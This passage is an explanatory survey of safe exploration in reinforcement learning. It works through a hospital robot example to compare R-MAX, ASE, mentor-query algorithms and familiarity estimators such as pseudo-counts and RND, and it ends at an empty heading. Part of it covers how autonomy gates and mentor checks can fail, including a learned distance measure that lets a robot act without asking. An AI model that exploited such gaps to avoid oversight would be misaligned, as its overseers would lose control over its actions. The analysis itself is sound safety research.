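Strehl and colleagues state that their definition does not limit when the agent acts badly or how badly it acts. Unlike a PAC learner, a PAC-MDP agent can make its mistakes at any time. For example, if a door that is almost always locked is open one night in the robot's tenth year, R-MAX sends the robot through because the moves beyond it are still unknown.

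The number of bad steps also doesn't reflect how severe a mistake is. In the example with one delivery every ten moves, only the fatal move and those shortly before it count as bad, a couple of dozen steps in all. No step after the fall is bad, because the robot can't earn any reward at the bottom of the stairs, so V* is 0 there and every action is optimal. A robot that explores for months without an accident will therefore have many more bad steps than one that falls on its first morning.

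With discounting, early rewards count most, so a learner can never make up for what Kearns and Singh call its "youthful mistakes". They therefore thought the most one could ask was near-optimal behaviour from the learner's current state, as if time had just restarted. Brafman and Tennenholtz use average reward instead and compare R-MAX with what a policy can guarantee from the worst starting state. The bottom of the stairs is a possible starting state, and every policy earns 0 from there, so their theorem gives the hospital no guarantee. They say their results are mainly interesting where the agent can get from any state to any other.

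The R-MAX robot seeks out state-action pairs with low counts, whereas a gated robot would phone the porter when it met one. R-MAX is typical of its field. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) describes a large family of methods that steer agents towards less-visited pairs or add a bonus for uncertain ones. These methods aim to gather data quickly, which is reasonable in a simulator. A designer can keep the table of counts and reverse the robot's response to low ones, but the PAC-MDP proof then no longer holds, because it relies on the agent visiting unknown pairs until they become known.

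An action can have a high count and a predictable result and still be unacceptable. Suppose a porter carries the robot back up after every fall. After 450 falls, the robot can predict the result of the stairwell move very well, so a gate based only on the count would let it make the move alone. R-MAX would probably avoid the move by then, because falling delays the next delivery. But its plans would account only for the lost time, not for the broken medicine bottles or the visitor on the stairs, unless someone had included those in the reward.

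A pair with a high count can also carry a small risk of disaster. Say the robot has used the corridor along the top of the stairs 450 times without going over the edge. If the true chance of going over is 0.6% per crossing, the robot would still have a clean record that long about 7% of the time. An estimate of 0 is then well within 0.1 of the truth, so the pair counts as known. At 20 crossings a day, the robot would last about eight days on average. Premise 2 therefore needs predictions that rule out every intolerable outcome, which is much more than accuracy to within ε, and a description of which outcomes are intolerable.

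### Heaven or Hell

Plaut and colleagues show that even a cleverer algorithm could not explore the hospital without falling, using what they call the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no information about which action is which.

Suppose the agent picks the left action with probability p. If Hell is on the left, the agent enters it with probability p, and if Hell is on the right, with probability 1 − p. At least one of these probabilities is 1/2 or more, so for every algorithm there is an arrangement in which the agent has at least an even chance of entering Hell on its first move. The agent can't avoid this by learning, because the only informative experience is irreversible.

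If the stairwell move is equally likely to be any of the 200, a first delivery that uses 20 different untried moves has a 10% chance of sending the robot down the stairs, which is a serious risk.

Caution alone can't guarantee high reward, because an action the agent never tries might be the best one available. A pessimistic version of R-MAX would assume that every unknown state-action pair leads to a state with zero reward. With an empty table, the robot would have no reason to go anywhere. If someone taught it one delivery loop, it would stay on that loop forever, even if the next corridor led to the pharmacy.

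Brafman and Tennenholtz described nearly the same situation in 2002. In their example, one action in the starting state is right and every other action leads to a state of very low value. They concede that a learner without prior knowledge cannot be expected to guess the right action. It has to try the others and compare.

All the ways around this require adding something to the original problem. Researchers most often assume that the agent can recover from any error, for instance because someone periodically resets it to the start. Others judge the agent only by how well it acts from the states it reaches, so a robot that has fallen down the stairs can still count as a success if it acts well from the bottom. The remaining options are to give the agent prior knowledge or help from a mentor.

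### Practising on a low rope

*Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2021) relies on prior knowledge. Its example is Philippe Petit, who walked a tightrope between two skyscrapers in 1974. Someone planning such a walk would practise on a similar rope a few feet off the ground, where a fall does no harm, and apply what they learned to the high rope.

"Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies" marks dangerous actions with a negative reward and defines a guarantee called Safe-PAC-MDP. The guarantee requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never takes a dangerous action during an endless run. The number of steps on which the agent does more than ε worse than the best safe policy must also stay below a polynomial bound. Requiring safety over the whole run is much stricter than requiring a high probability of safety at each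 step. A robot with a 99.99% chance of surviving each move has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 100,000 moves.

An action with no negative reward can still be dangerous, because the harm may come later. A tightrope walker who loses balance has not yet been hurt, but no longer has a good option. The agent therefore keeps a safe set of state-action pairs. No pair in the set has a negative reward, and every state that could follow a pair has at least one action in the set. An agent that starts in the set and takes only actions from it can never leave it.

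The algorithm, Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE), works like this:

1. It starts with a small safe set supplied by the designer.
2. It makes an optimistic plan for reaching the goal, somewhat as R-MAX does.
3. If every pair the plan might visit is in the safe set, the agent follows the plan.
4. If not, the agent looks for pairs inside the safe set that resemble the uncertain parts of the plan and the routes back from them. It practises there.
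5. It transfers the results to the untried pairs and adds those it can now show to be safe. If there is nothing relevant left to practise on, it rules those parts of the plan out and makes a new one.

The hospital robot could first practise in a ground-floor corridor with the same flooring as the corridor above the stairs. If it never drifts more than a few centimetres there, it can infer that it won't go over the edge upstairs. The safety proof fails only if the transferred estimates are wrong. The algorithm updates the estimate for each state-action pair only a limited number of times, so the total probability of an error stays below δ however long the robot runs.

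ASE adds an action to the safe set only if the agent can then return to the initial safe set using only safe actions. Suppose the robot could enter a storeroom whose door locks behind it. It would come to no harm there, but it could make no more deliveries. Roderick and colleagues call such places safe islands. They worry most about islands that have a safe exit the agent hasn't yet shown to be safe. If the only way out of a basement is a ramp, and the basement contains nothing similar to practise on, a cautious robot could stay there forever. The return requirement prevents this, but it also rules out worthwhile one-way trips.

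### What happened in the experiments

Roderick and colleagues tested ASE in two small simulated worlds. One was a grid with a 7 × 7 island in the centre and four 5 × 5 islands around it, separated by one-cell-wide strips of dangerous cells. The agent could jump over the strips, but it slipped sideways 60% of the time. The other was a platform game with surfaces of sand, ice and concrete, which affected how high the agent could jump. Some jumps doomed the agent before it had touched anything dangerous.

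The comparison included R-MAX; MBIE, which explores only where a promising route might lead; and ε-greedy, which usually takes the action that looks best and sometimes a random one. All could use the same analogies as ASE. On average, each algorithm entered the following number of dangerous states:

| Algorithm | Grid world | Platform game |
|---|---|---|
| R-MAX | 5,016 | 542 |
| ε-greedy | 915 | 768 |
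| MBIE | 85 | 83 |
| ASE | 0 | 0 |

R-MAX could enter 5,016 dangerous states only because the agent restarted after each one ended the episode, whereas a real robot would have stopped at the first. ASE also took far fewer suboptimal steps than safe versions of R-MAX and ε-greedy. Roderick and colleagues built those versions because no existing algorithm had both guarantees.

These results show that the method works when its prior knowledge is correct. In the grid world, the designers told the agent that a move has the same effect in any two cells within five steps of each other, which was true in that world. The experiments don't show what happens when an analogy is false, for example because someone has polished the upstairs floor.

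### What the robot has to know beforehand

ASE needs four things from its designer:

- The rewards, including which actions are immediately dangerous. For the robot, this amounts to a map with the stairwell marked on it.
- An initial safe set that the robot can move around in freely. Without one, there is no safe first move.
- The analogies. For any two pairs, the designer must say how their outcomes correspond and give a limit on how much the probabilities differ.
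- A minimum probability. Any outcome that can happen at all must happen at least this often.

Knowing the minimum probability of any possible outcome helps the robot rule out a rare slip over the edge. If the designer knows that every possible outcome has a probability of at least 5%, 450 crossings without a slip are enough, because a 5% risk would stay hidden that long only about once in ten billion runs. If the true minimum might be 0.1%, the same record is weak evidence, since a risk that small would stay hidden 64% of the time. A designer who sets the minimum too high makes the robot treat the corridor as familiar before it has enough evidence.

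The guarantee also depends on the environment. Whenever the robot could safely extend its safe set, the set must already contain something similar enough to every part of the new route back. Roderick and colleagues admit that this may seem stringent, but argue that near-optimal behaviour requires it. They also assume that the robot can get from one safe place to another in reasonable time.

The hospital robot doesn't have this much knowledge, because we assumed that nobody had told it about the stairs. In both test worlds, the agent knew from the start which places were dangerous and had to learn how its own moves worked. R-MAX can use such knowledge too. The version that Strehl and colleagues analyse accepts an upper limit on the value of each state-action pair. A designer who knows that the stairwell move is dangerous can set that move's limit to 0. The robot will then almost certainly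 never try it, because another move at that junction always looks better.

More recent methods rely on similar assumptions. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability, the agent stays safe at every step, but it assumes a set of states known to be safe at the start and a constant L that limits how quickly safety changes with distance. If a spot has a safety score of at least 5, then a spot at distance d scores at least 5 − Ld. This assumption suits a gentle slope better than the top of a staircase, where safety can change sharply within a few centimetres and L would have to be huge.

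*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) starts from a policy that is already safe. Before each action, the agent adds up the harm so far, the expected harm from taking the action and then handing control to the safe policy, and an allowance for its model's uncertainty. If the total reaches a fixed limit, the safe policy takes over. This is an autonomy gate with the safe policy as the mentor. Unlike the robot's visit counts, it accounts for stakes as well as familiarity. But someone has to supply the safe policy in advance, whereas Plaut and colleagues' agent starts with no prior knowledge because a mentor, such as the porter, can provide it one junction at a time.

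## Asking a mentor in unfamiliar situations

A robot that phones the porter is useful only if the calls become rare, which is premise 3. The strongest support for this premise comes from Plaut and colleagues, who proved that an agent with a mentor can earn nearly as much reward as the mentor would, while the share of decisions it asks about falls towards zero. Their proof allows irreversible errors and infinitely many states. But the share can fall extremely slowly. If it takes ten numbers to describe the robot's situation, their formula allows roughly 530,000 calls in a run of a million moves.

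### The algorithm, line by line

The agent has a default policy, which is an ordinary learning algorithm that tries to predict the mentor's actions. It would do well in a world without irreversible errors. Around it sits an autonomy gate. The agent describes each state by n numbers, which for the robot might be its two coordinates on a floor plan. It also keeps a list of unfamiliar states in which it asked for help, along with the action the mentor showed it in each. The list starts empty, and each step goes like this:

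1. The agent observes its current state.
2. It gives the default policy a simulated history, in which the agent always did what the default policy proposed.
3. The default policy flips a biased coin to decide whether to request a spot check, which would show it the mentor's action for this state.
4. The default policy proposes an action.
5. The agent searches its list for states where the mentor chose that same action, and measures the distance from the current state to the nearest one.
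6. If the distance is greater than a threshold ε, or there is no such state, the agent asks the mentor, takes the action the mentor shows, and adds the state and action to the list.
7. Otherwise, the agent takes the proposed action. If the coin called for a spot check, the agent also asks the mentor, but only so that the default policy can learn from the answer.

The simulated history is necessary because the default policy's own guarantee assumes that nobody overrides it.

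The familiarity signal is the distance in step 5, and a small distance means "familiar". The search covers only states where the mentor chose the proposed action, so only experience the mentor has vetted counts. Suppose the default policy proposes turning left at a spot 1 cm from where the porter told the robot to turn right. If the nearest place where the porter chose "left" is 3 metres away, the distance is 3 metres and the robot phones. A robot that has fallen down the stairs 450 times still has no entry for the stairwell move, because the porter never chose it.

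### When a neighbour's advice carries over

The gate relies on an assumption called local generalization. Let μ_t(s, a) be the probability that action a in state s avoids a catastrophe at step t, and let π^m(s) be the mentor's action in s. The assumption is that there is a constant L such that, for all states s and s′,

|μ_t(s, π^m(s)) − μ_t(s, π^m(s′))| ≤ L‖s − s′‖,

where ‖s − s′‖ is the distance between the states. The left side is the change in risk when the agent is in s but does what the mentor would do in s′. Advice from a metre away can therefore add a risk of at most L, and advice from a centimetre away at most L/100.

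Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide, which probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, describing spots by size alone could break the assumption. The designer would need a description that places the two spots far apart.

A careful porter can help the assumption hold at the top of a staircase, where a few centimetres can separate a safe move from a fatal one, because the assumption is about the mentor's advice. If the porter sends the robot forward until it is 10 cm from the point where "forward" becomes fatal, reusing that advice at the fatal point raises the risk from 0 to 1, so L must be at least 10 per metre. If the porter always turns the robot back a metre before that point, an L of 1 per metre is enough for the stairs. With a threshold of 1 cm, this robot would never go over the edge, because it only reuses a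 "forward" within 1 cm of where the porter gave it.

The agent doesn't need to know L, but it must measure distances correctly. Plaut and colleagues note that without local generalization, avoiding catastrophe is impossible even when the mentor's policy is otherwise easy to learn.

### Regret for catastrophes and for reward

Regret is the gap between the mentor's performance and the agent's. For catastrophes, one version adds up the differences in μ over a run of T steps and takes the expected value:

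E[ Σ_t ( μ_t(s_t, π^m(s_t)) − μ_t(s_t, a_t) ) ].

The aim is for this total to go to zero as T grows. A small average would not be enough, because small risks add up over a long run. In their earlier paper on avoiding catastrophe, Plaut and colleagues instead multiplied the μ values together, which gives the probability of surviving the whole run. The later paper also bounds a logarithmic form of that measure.

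The total of added risks can go to zero as runs get longer because the agent chooses its threshold to suit the run length T. A robot with a longer planned run uses a stricter threshold from its first day.

For reward, Plaut and colleagues compare two separate runs from the same starting point, one by the mentor and one by the agent, and require the agent's average regret per step to go to zero. If the agent ends up in "Hell" while the mentor is in "Heaven", its regret grows at every later step. This standard is much stricter than the PAC-MDP definition, under which a robot at the bottom of the stairs makes no more bad steps.

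### Few mistakes, and small ones

The agent adds risk only when it takes an action from the default policy that differs from the mentor's. In each such case, the mentor chose the same action in some state within distance ε, so by local generalization the added risk is at most Lε. The total added risk is therefore at most Lε times the number of mistakes the default policy makes.

To limit the number of mistakes, the proof assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a learnable class that the agent knows. Finite VC dimension is enough if the states are "smooth", meaning that no small region is ever too likely to contain the next state. Smoothness rules out the adversary who made a KWIK learner ask forever about loads on the ramp, because that adversary had to aim each load at an ever smaller gap. If the adversary can choose states exactly, the class needs a finite Littlestone dimension, which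 is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force the best learner to make on it.

If the default policy received the mentor's action at every step, it would make about d log T mistakes, where d is the VC dimension. With a spot check at one step in ten, it can make about ten times as many.

The number of calls is limited because the robot eventually runs out of unfamiliar places. Among the unfamiliar states where it called and the default policy was right, any two with the same mentor action must be more than ε apart, because otherwise the later one would have counted as familiar. Only about 1/ε^n points spaced that far apart fit into a region of fixed size. The remaining calls are spot checks and calls where the default policy was wrong, and both are limited in number.

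The proof then derives high reward from safety without changing the algorithm. Because the agent never observes μ, the same run satisfies the safety bound for every μ that obeys local generalization. So μ can stand for the probability of landing in any chosen set of states, and the bound limits how far the agent's probability of being in that set can fall below the mentor's. This holds for every set and every step, so the agent's states are distributed much like the mentor's. If the bound is 0.1 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent loses at most about 0.1 per step by being in worse states than the mentor.

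### A million decisions

Plaut and colleagues set the threshold to ε = T^(−1/(n+1)). The number of calls then grows at most as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring constant factors. The table shows the threshold and the number of calls for a run of T = 1,000,000 steps. Its last column shows how long a run would have to be for the robot to call at only 1% of its steps.

| Dimensions n | Threshold ε | Calls in 1,000,000 steps | Run length for 1% calls |
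|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 32,000 | 10^8 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 10^12 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 320,000 | 10^24 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 530,000 | 10^44 |

At one move per second, the robot with two coordinates would call the porter every ten seconds on average, and a run of 10^12 steps would take about 32,000 years. Ten dimensions are not many for a real robot, which might need to track its position, heading, speed, load, battery level, the time of day and how crowded the corridor is. With ten, it would call the porter on more than half of its steps. Its gate would also be so loose that, if each coordinate runs from 0 to 1, two loads that differ by a quarter of the maximum weight could count as the same situation.

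Most of these calls are spot checks. In two dimensions, unfamiliar states account for about 10,000 calls, the number of 1 cm squares in a square metre, and spot checks account for the other 100,000 or so. A robot that keeps to a few corridors would therefore meet fewer unfamiliar states than the bound allows, but it would make just as many spot checks.

The safety bound is also weak at this scale. In two dimensions, the default policy makes about 10 mistakes, each adding a risk of at most 0.01L, for a total of 0.1L. This total omits a factor of log T, which is about 14. Including it raises the bound to 1.4 for L = 1, which is no constraint because a probability can't exceed 1.

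These are upper limits, and a real robot could do much better. Plaut and colleagues think that a set of examples collected in advance could improve the bounds significantly, because the agent would no longer have to cover the whole space with its own questions. They say the current algorithm is not ready for practical use. One reason is that the version for smooth states keeps a weight for each policy in a large approximate list. For a class of VC dimension 2 and a million steps, their bound on the size of that list is about 1.7 quadrillion. So premise 3 is true in the limit under these assumptions, but the theorem gives a hospital little reason to expect that its robot will rarely ask for help.

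### Planning for the worst plausible world

An agent can also decide when to ask without measuring distances. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an agent that weighs many world-models. A world-model is a candidate rule for what the agent will observe and earn after each action, given everything that has happened so far. The agent works as follows:

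1. It gives every world-model a weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule, so that models which predicted the evidence well gain weight.
2. It takes models from the top of the ranking until their combined weight exceeds a fixed fraction β, such as 0.95.
3. It finds the lowest value that any of these models predicts for each plan, and selects the plan for which this lowest value is highest.
4. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their weights, and computes what the mentor would earn in that world.
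5. If the mentor would earn more than the selected plan's worst-case value by at least a random margin, the agent defers to the mentor. It also defers if the worst-case value of every plan is zero.

Suppose the robot gives a weight of 0.6 to a model in which a new shortcut works and 0.3 to one in which it ends at the stairs. With β = 0.85, both models count. The shortcut is worth 0.9 in the first and 0 in the second, while the usual corridor is worth 0.5 and 0.4. The robot plans to use the corridor, because its worst case is 0.4 and the shortcut's is 0. With β = 0.5, it would consider only the first model and take the shortcut. If the robot with β = 0.85 draws the first model and a porter who uses the shortcut, the porter would earn 0.9, which is 0.5 more than the corridor's worst case. With a margin drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, the robot has a 25% chance of phoning.

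Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and that its probability of deferring goes to zero. Their safety theorem covers any event E that has not yet happened, such as the robot falling. If β is close enough to 1, then with high probability the agent never causes E for the first time, though the mentor might. Nobody needs to describe E to the agent or even know that it is dangerous.

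The proof uses a world-model that matches the true world until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Before E happens, this model predicts the evidence exactly as well as the truth, so safe experience cannot provide evidence against it relative to the truth. If β is high enough, the model stays among those the agent considers. Any plan that would cause E immediately then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent picks another plan or defers.

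The probability that this protection fails is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the doom-predicting model's initial weight. If w is one in a million, the hospital needs β = 0.99999999 to guarantee a failure probability of at most 1%. A robot that pessimistic might keep phoning its mentor for a very long time. The theorem on deferring gives no rate, and Cohen and Hutter know of no finite performance bounds for agents in environments this general, except for one kind of prediction error.

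The safety theorem also covers harmless events. A sufficiently pessimistic robot that has never used the new lift will probably wait for the porter to use it first. This delay is acceptable in a hospital with a stairwell, but it means the mentor also has to be the first to try many useful new things.

The agent can still outperform its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin, although heads gives a reward of 1 and tails only 1/2. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. The main obstacle is computation. The set of world-models can include every computable one, which makes it easy to believe that the true world is among them, but nobody can compute the weights for such a set.

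### Delegating when hypotheses disagree

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, got explicit rates by starting the agent with a much smaller set of possibilities, a finite list of hypotheses. Each hypothesis describes how the environment works and how the mentor, whom Kosoy calls the advisor, behaves in it. Under every hypothesis, the advisor must be "sane", meaning it never takes an action that destroys long-term value and has at least some small probability of taking a long-term optimal action.

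At the start of each interval, the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks every hypothesis still on its list. If the advisor has zero probability of taking that action in that state under any of them, the agent delegates the decision. Otherwise, it acts alone, because a sane advisor never enters a trap, so any action the advisor might take is safe. This resembles the enumeration algorithm in KWIK learning, but Kosoy's agent also drops hypotheses that have merely become improbable, so it has a small chance of dropping the true one.

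The number of delegations grows as the fourth root of 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter. For a horizon of a million steps, that is about 32 delegations, ignoring constants, compared with 100,000 calls for the robot with two coordinates. The regret is about 3% of the highest possible value.

A short list of hypotheses makes this possible, and the constants in the regret bound grow quickly with the list's length. With 100 hypotheses, four actions and an advisor who acts optimally at least 10% of the time, the bound is informative only for horizons of more than about 64 trillion steps, even with the remaining constants set to 1. A tighter analysis might well reduce this number.

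The advisor can be mediocre at the task, since the agent can learn to do better, but it must always avoid traps. A porter who gets lost nine times out of ten could still be sane, but not if they send the robot towards the stairs even once a year. Kosoy argues that people are a natural source of this knowledge because much of what they know about a task is intuitive and hard to specify formally.

### When nobody answers the phone

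Giving each AI system a human supervisor may become impractical as more systems come into use. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) therefore studies an agent that has no mentor but can always safely do nothing. In each round, the agent either abstains, which earns 0, or commits to a policy it learned earlier, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The robot, for example, might commit to carrying a load in its usual way or abstain by leaving it where it is.

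The agent measures how unfamiliar an input is by its distance from a central point where committing is known to be worthwhile. It assumes that the expected reward changes by at most L per unit of distance, so committing near the centre can't be disastrous. The algorithm draws a ball of radius ln T around the centre and divides it into small boxes. It always abstains outside the ball. In each box, it commits until the evidence shows that doing so is harmful, and abstains there from then on. The agent therefore learns from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic, whereas Plaut and colleagues' agent learns only from its mentor.

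Some caution of this kind is necessary, because any agent that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret if extreme inputs are common enough. But if all inputs are far from the centre, the agent cannot safely learn whether committing would help, and no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret goes to zero.

Liaw and Plaut proved that their algorithm's average regret goes to zero when inputs are drawn independently from any fixed distribution. For 1,000,000 rounds and two dimensions, the main term of their bound on total regret is about 83 million, ignoring constants, while an agent that always abstained would have a total regret of at most 1 million. The bound drops below the maximum regret of always abstaining only at about 10^20 rounds.

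The trusted ball also grows with the length of the run, because a longer run gives the agent more time to make up for a larger loss. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that errors in their model are irreparable only for a fixed T. But a robot that goes down the stairwell can't get back up, however many deliveries remain. If the stairwell lies among familiar junctions, it violates the assumption that reward changes gradually with distance, and the algorithm could send the robot down it to gather data.

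### What each result assumes and proves

| | Plaut and colleagues | Cohen and Hutter | Kosoy | Liaw and Plaut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis class | A known, learnable class that contains the mentor's policy | Countable sets that contain the true world and the mentor's policy | A finite list that contains the true world and advisor | Any reward function that changes by at most a known L per unit of distance |
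| State space | Infinite, with a distance between states | None needed; models can use the whole history | Finite | Infinite, with independent inputs |
| Mentor | Always answers; can be suboptimal | Always answers; must not cause the event itself | Always answers; never enters a trap | None, but abstaining is always safe |
| Computation | Exact distances and a very long list of policies | Intractable in general | Feasible for a short list | Light in few dimensions |
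| Result | Nearly the mentor's reward, with a falling share of calls | At least the mentor's performance in the limit; probably no unprecedented events | Nearly optimal reward with few delegations | Average regret goes to zero |

### How the robot could still fall

All the results with a mentor assume that the truth is in the class. The fire door that closes at night breaks this assumption, because the porter's advice there depends on the hour, which the robot's state leaves out. At night, the robot is therefore at distance zero from a daytime query where the porter said "forward", and it treats the situation as familiar. Cohen and Hutter warn that in a changing environment, an action the mentor once took in a state may no longer be safe there. Their agent can handle this because its world-models can depend on the whole history, but this generality requires more computation.

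The mentor also has to be competent. Plaut and colleagues' agent matches its mentor's safety and can't be expected to exceed it, so if a porter sometimes chooses the stairs, the robot will too. A learner can correct a fallible expert when errors do little harm. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) gives an algorithm that learns when to consult an expert and how to correct the answers, with regret that grows only as √T, up to a logarithmic factor. But it assumes a limit on the loss in any one round, and a robot can't safely learn from experience that the porter was wrong about the stairs.

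The mentors in these proofs choose actions instead of approving them, which is probably easier to do competently. Cohen and Hutter point out that a person may fail to recognize that a sequence of actions leads to disaster, even if they would never take those actions themselves. The testers who missed most of the dangerous commands had to spot the danger in someone else's proposal, whereas a porter who has to say where to go next only needs to know a safe route.

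The mentor must also answer every call before the robot moves, even when many robots call at once, as Waymo's cars did during the power cut. The bounds limit the total number of calls, but not how many arrive at the same time.

Finally, the familiarity test has to be correct. Plaut and colleagues' proof needs exact distances, which they compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. Building such a detector remains a major open problem. The proof also takes the distances as given, so the default policy can't influence them. Cohen and Hutter's agent and Kosoy's agent each use the same beliefs to plan and to decide when to ask, but Bayes' rule determines those beliefs from the evidence, so the agents can't adjust them to avoid asking. A robot that learned its distance measure from camera pictures might have neither protection. If one network both proposed the moves and measured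 the distances, it could mistake the stairwell for a ramp. That error would make it propose the fatal move and also measure a short distance, so the robot would act without asking.

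## Estimating familiarity when no situation repeats

Visit counts help little when the hospital robot's state is a camera picture, because pictures almost never repeat exactly. Comparing pictures pixel by pixel doesn't help much either, because turning the camera a few degrees changes nearly every pixel, while a tray on the floor changes only a few. An agent built on a language model has the same problem with text, since each decision depends on a long record of instructions, files and earlier commands that has almost certainly never occurred before. Researchers have found several ways to use a trained model to estimate familiarity instead.

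### Pseudo-counts

Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, found a way to get something like a visit count from a density model, which gives every possible situation a probability based on the situations observed so far. Let ρ be the present probability of situation x, and let ρ′ be its probability after the model observes x once more. If these probabilities came from real counts, with N occurrences of x in n observations, then

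ρ = N/n and ρ′ = (N + 1)/(n + 1).

The model supplies ρ and ρ′, which leaves two equations with two unknowns. The first gives n = N/ρ. Substituting this into the second and solving for N gives the pseudo-count:

N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ).

For a plain frequency table, the formula returns the true count. If x occurred 10 times in 100 observations, ρ is 0.1 and ρ′ is 11/101, or about 0.1089. The pseudo-count is then 0.0891/0.00891 = 10.

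Now suppose the model describes each junction by its floor and its door, and treats the two as independent. In 100 observations the robot has seen a blue floor 20 times and a glass door 30 times, but never both together. For a junction with both, ρ = 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. One visit would raise this to 21/101 × 31/101, or about 0.0638, so the pseudo-count is about 14.7. A gate with a threshold of 5 would let the robot act alone at a junction it has never visited. That is useful if only the floor and door matter, but a junction with the same floor and door at the top of a staircase would also get 14.7.

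Bellemare and colleagues tested their method on Freeway, an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero the first time and then grew roughly in line with real crossings. It also rose slightly while the chicken only waited at the start, because the two situations look partly alike. By the end, the chicken had been at the start about 140,000 times and at the far side 1,285 times. The pseudo-counts were only a fraction of these numbers, and the ratio between them was different too. So a designer can't take a threshold of 5 real visits and apply it to pseudo-counts.

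Computing ρ′ requires a trial update of the model for every reading. If the update leaves a positive probability unchanged, the formula divides by zero and the pseudo-count is infinite. A density model that has stopped learning would therefore make every reading with positive probability look perfectly familiar.

### Predicting a random network

Random network distillation (RND), which Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, needs no probabilities. It works as follows:

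1. The designer creates a neural network with random weights, called the target, and never changes it. The target turns each picture into a list of arbitrary numbers.
2. A second network, the predictor, learns to reproduce those numbers for pictures the agent has already seen.
3. For a new picture, the agent runs both networks and measures the difference between their outputs. A small difference means "familiar".

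The target's numbers are useless in themselves, but the target always gives the same output for the same picture, so practice can bring the robot's prediction error close to zero. If the robot's signal were instead its error in predicting which of two equally likely lifts comes first, the lifts would still look new after a thousand visits.

Burda and colleagues illustrated this with handwritten digits by training a predictor on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit. The more examples it had of that digit, the smaller its error on new images of it. A new image is "familiar" here if training on earlier images has also made the predictor accurate on it. In principle, a powerful enough training method could make the predictor match the target on every possible image, so everything would look familiar. The experiment suggests that ordinary training doesn't go that far.

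RND takes little compute, since each reading needs only one pass through each network. The designer has to choose the size of both networks and how to scale the pictures. Scaling matters because the target network can't adapt, and if the pictures are badly scaled, its outputs may hardly differ between them. The error also has no natural unit, and its size varies between environments and during training.

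### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, trained five models to predict what an agent would observe after an action. Each model started from different random weights and learned from a different random sample of the agent's experience. The signal is the variance across the five models' predictions.

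Suppose the five models predict how many metres the robot will roll after a push. On a well-used corridor they might predict 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0, with a variance of 0.004. On an unfamiliar ramp they might predict 2.0, 0.5, 3.1, 1.2 and 2.4, with a variance of 0.83. At the lifts, all five would eventually predict the average outcome, so their variance would fall even though the outcome stays random. "Familiar" here means that there was enough data for separately trained models to agree. Pathak and colleagues expected this agreement to extend to new situations that resemble old ones.

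The ensemble can also predict a mentor's actions. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) trained one on a person's demonstrations and had the robot hand over control where the models proposed different actions. Their disagreement measures how well vetted experience covers a situation.

More models require more computation, because each one needs training and has to run at every decision. The designer chooses how many models to use, what they predict and how to keep them different enough for their agreement to be informative.

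### Distance to the nearest example

A trained network turns a picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that ideally places similar situations close together. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) measures the distance from a new picture's embedding to that of every training example and uses the k-th smallest distance to judge familiarity. A picture counts as familiar if at least k training examples lie within a threshold distance. Plaut and colleagues' mentor algorithm uses a similar distance test, but their proof assumes the distances are correct, whereas here a network has learned them.

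*Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) uses a smoother version. It treats the embeddings of a robot's training demonstrations as observations in a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which each observation reduces the uncertainty about points near it. The score is the remaining uncertainty at the new picture's embedding, which is close to 1 far from every demonstration. If n demonstrations share that embedding and all others are far away, the score is λ/(n + λ), where λ is a small constant. In this special case the score is equivalent to a visit count. With λ = 0.01, it is 0.0099 for one demonstration and 0.001 for ten.

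Distance scores require no second policy, but the agent must store its examples and compare each new situation with them. The designer must also choose k or its equivalent, how to scale the embedding, and which part of the network to take it from. In Keller and colleagues' tests, a score that combined the camera images, the instruction and the robot's own state did no better than chance at detecting a 3 cm error in the reported position of the arm. A score based on the robot's state alone detected the error perfectly.

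### From exploring to acting alone

Researchers invented pseudo-counts, RND and Pathak and colleagues' ensemble to help agents explore, by giving them a bonus for reaching something new. These methods worked well. Most earlier agents scored close to zero in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game full of traps. In 2016, an agent with pseudo-counts learned to get through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level, and in 2018 the best RND agent often found 22.

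If the signal wrongly marks a room as familiar, a game-playing agent may skip it and waste some training time. In an autonomy gate, the same error lets a robot act unsupervised. The opposite error, treating something familiar as new, tends to correct itself in both uses. An explorer that visits a room needlessly adds it to its experience, and a robot that phones needlessly gets another example from the porter. False familiarity in a gate isn't corrected this way, because the robot doesn't phone, so the porter never supplies the missing example.

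### Setting the threshold

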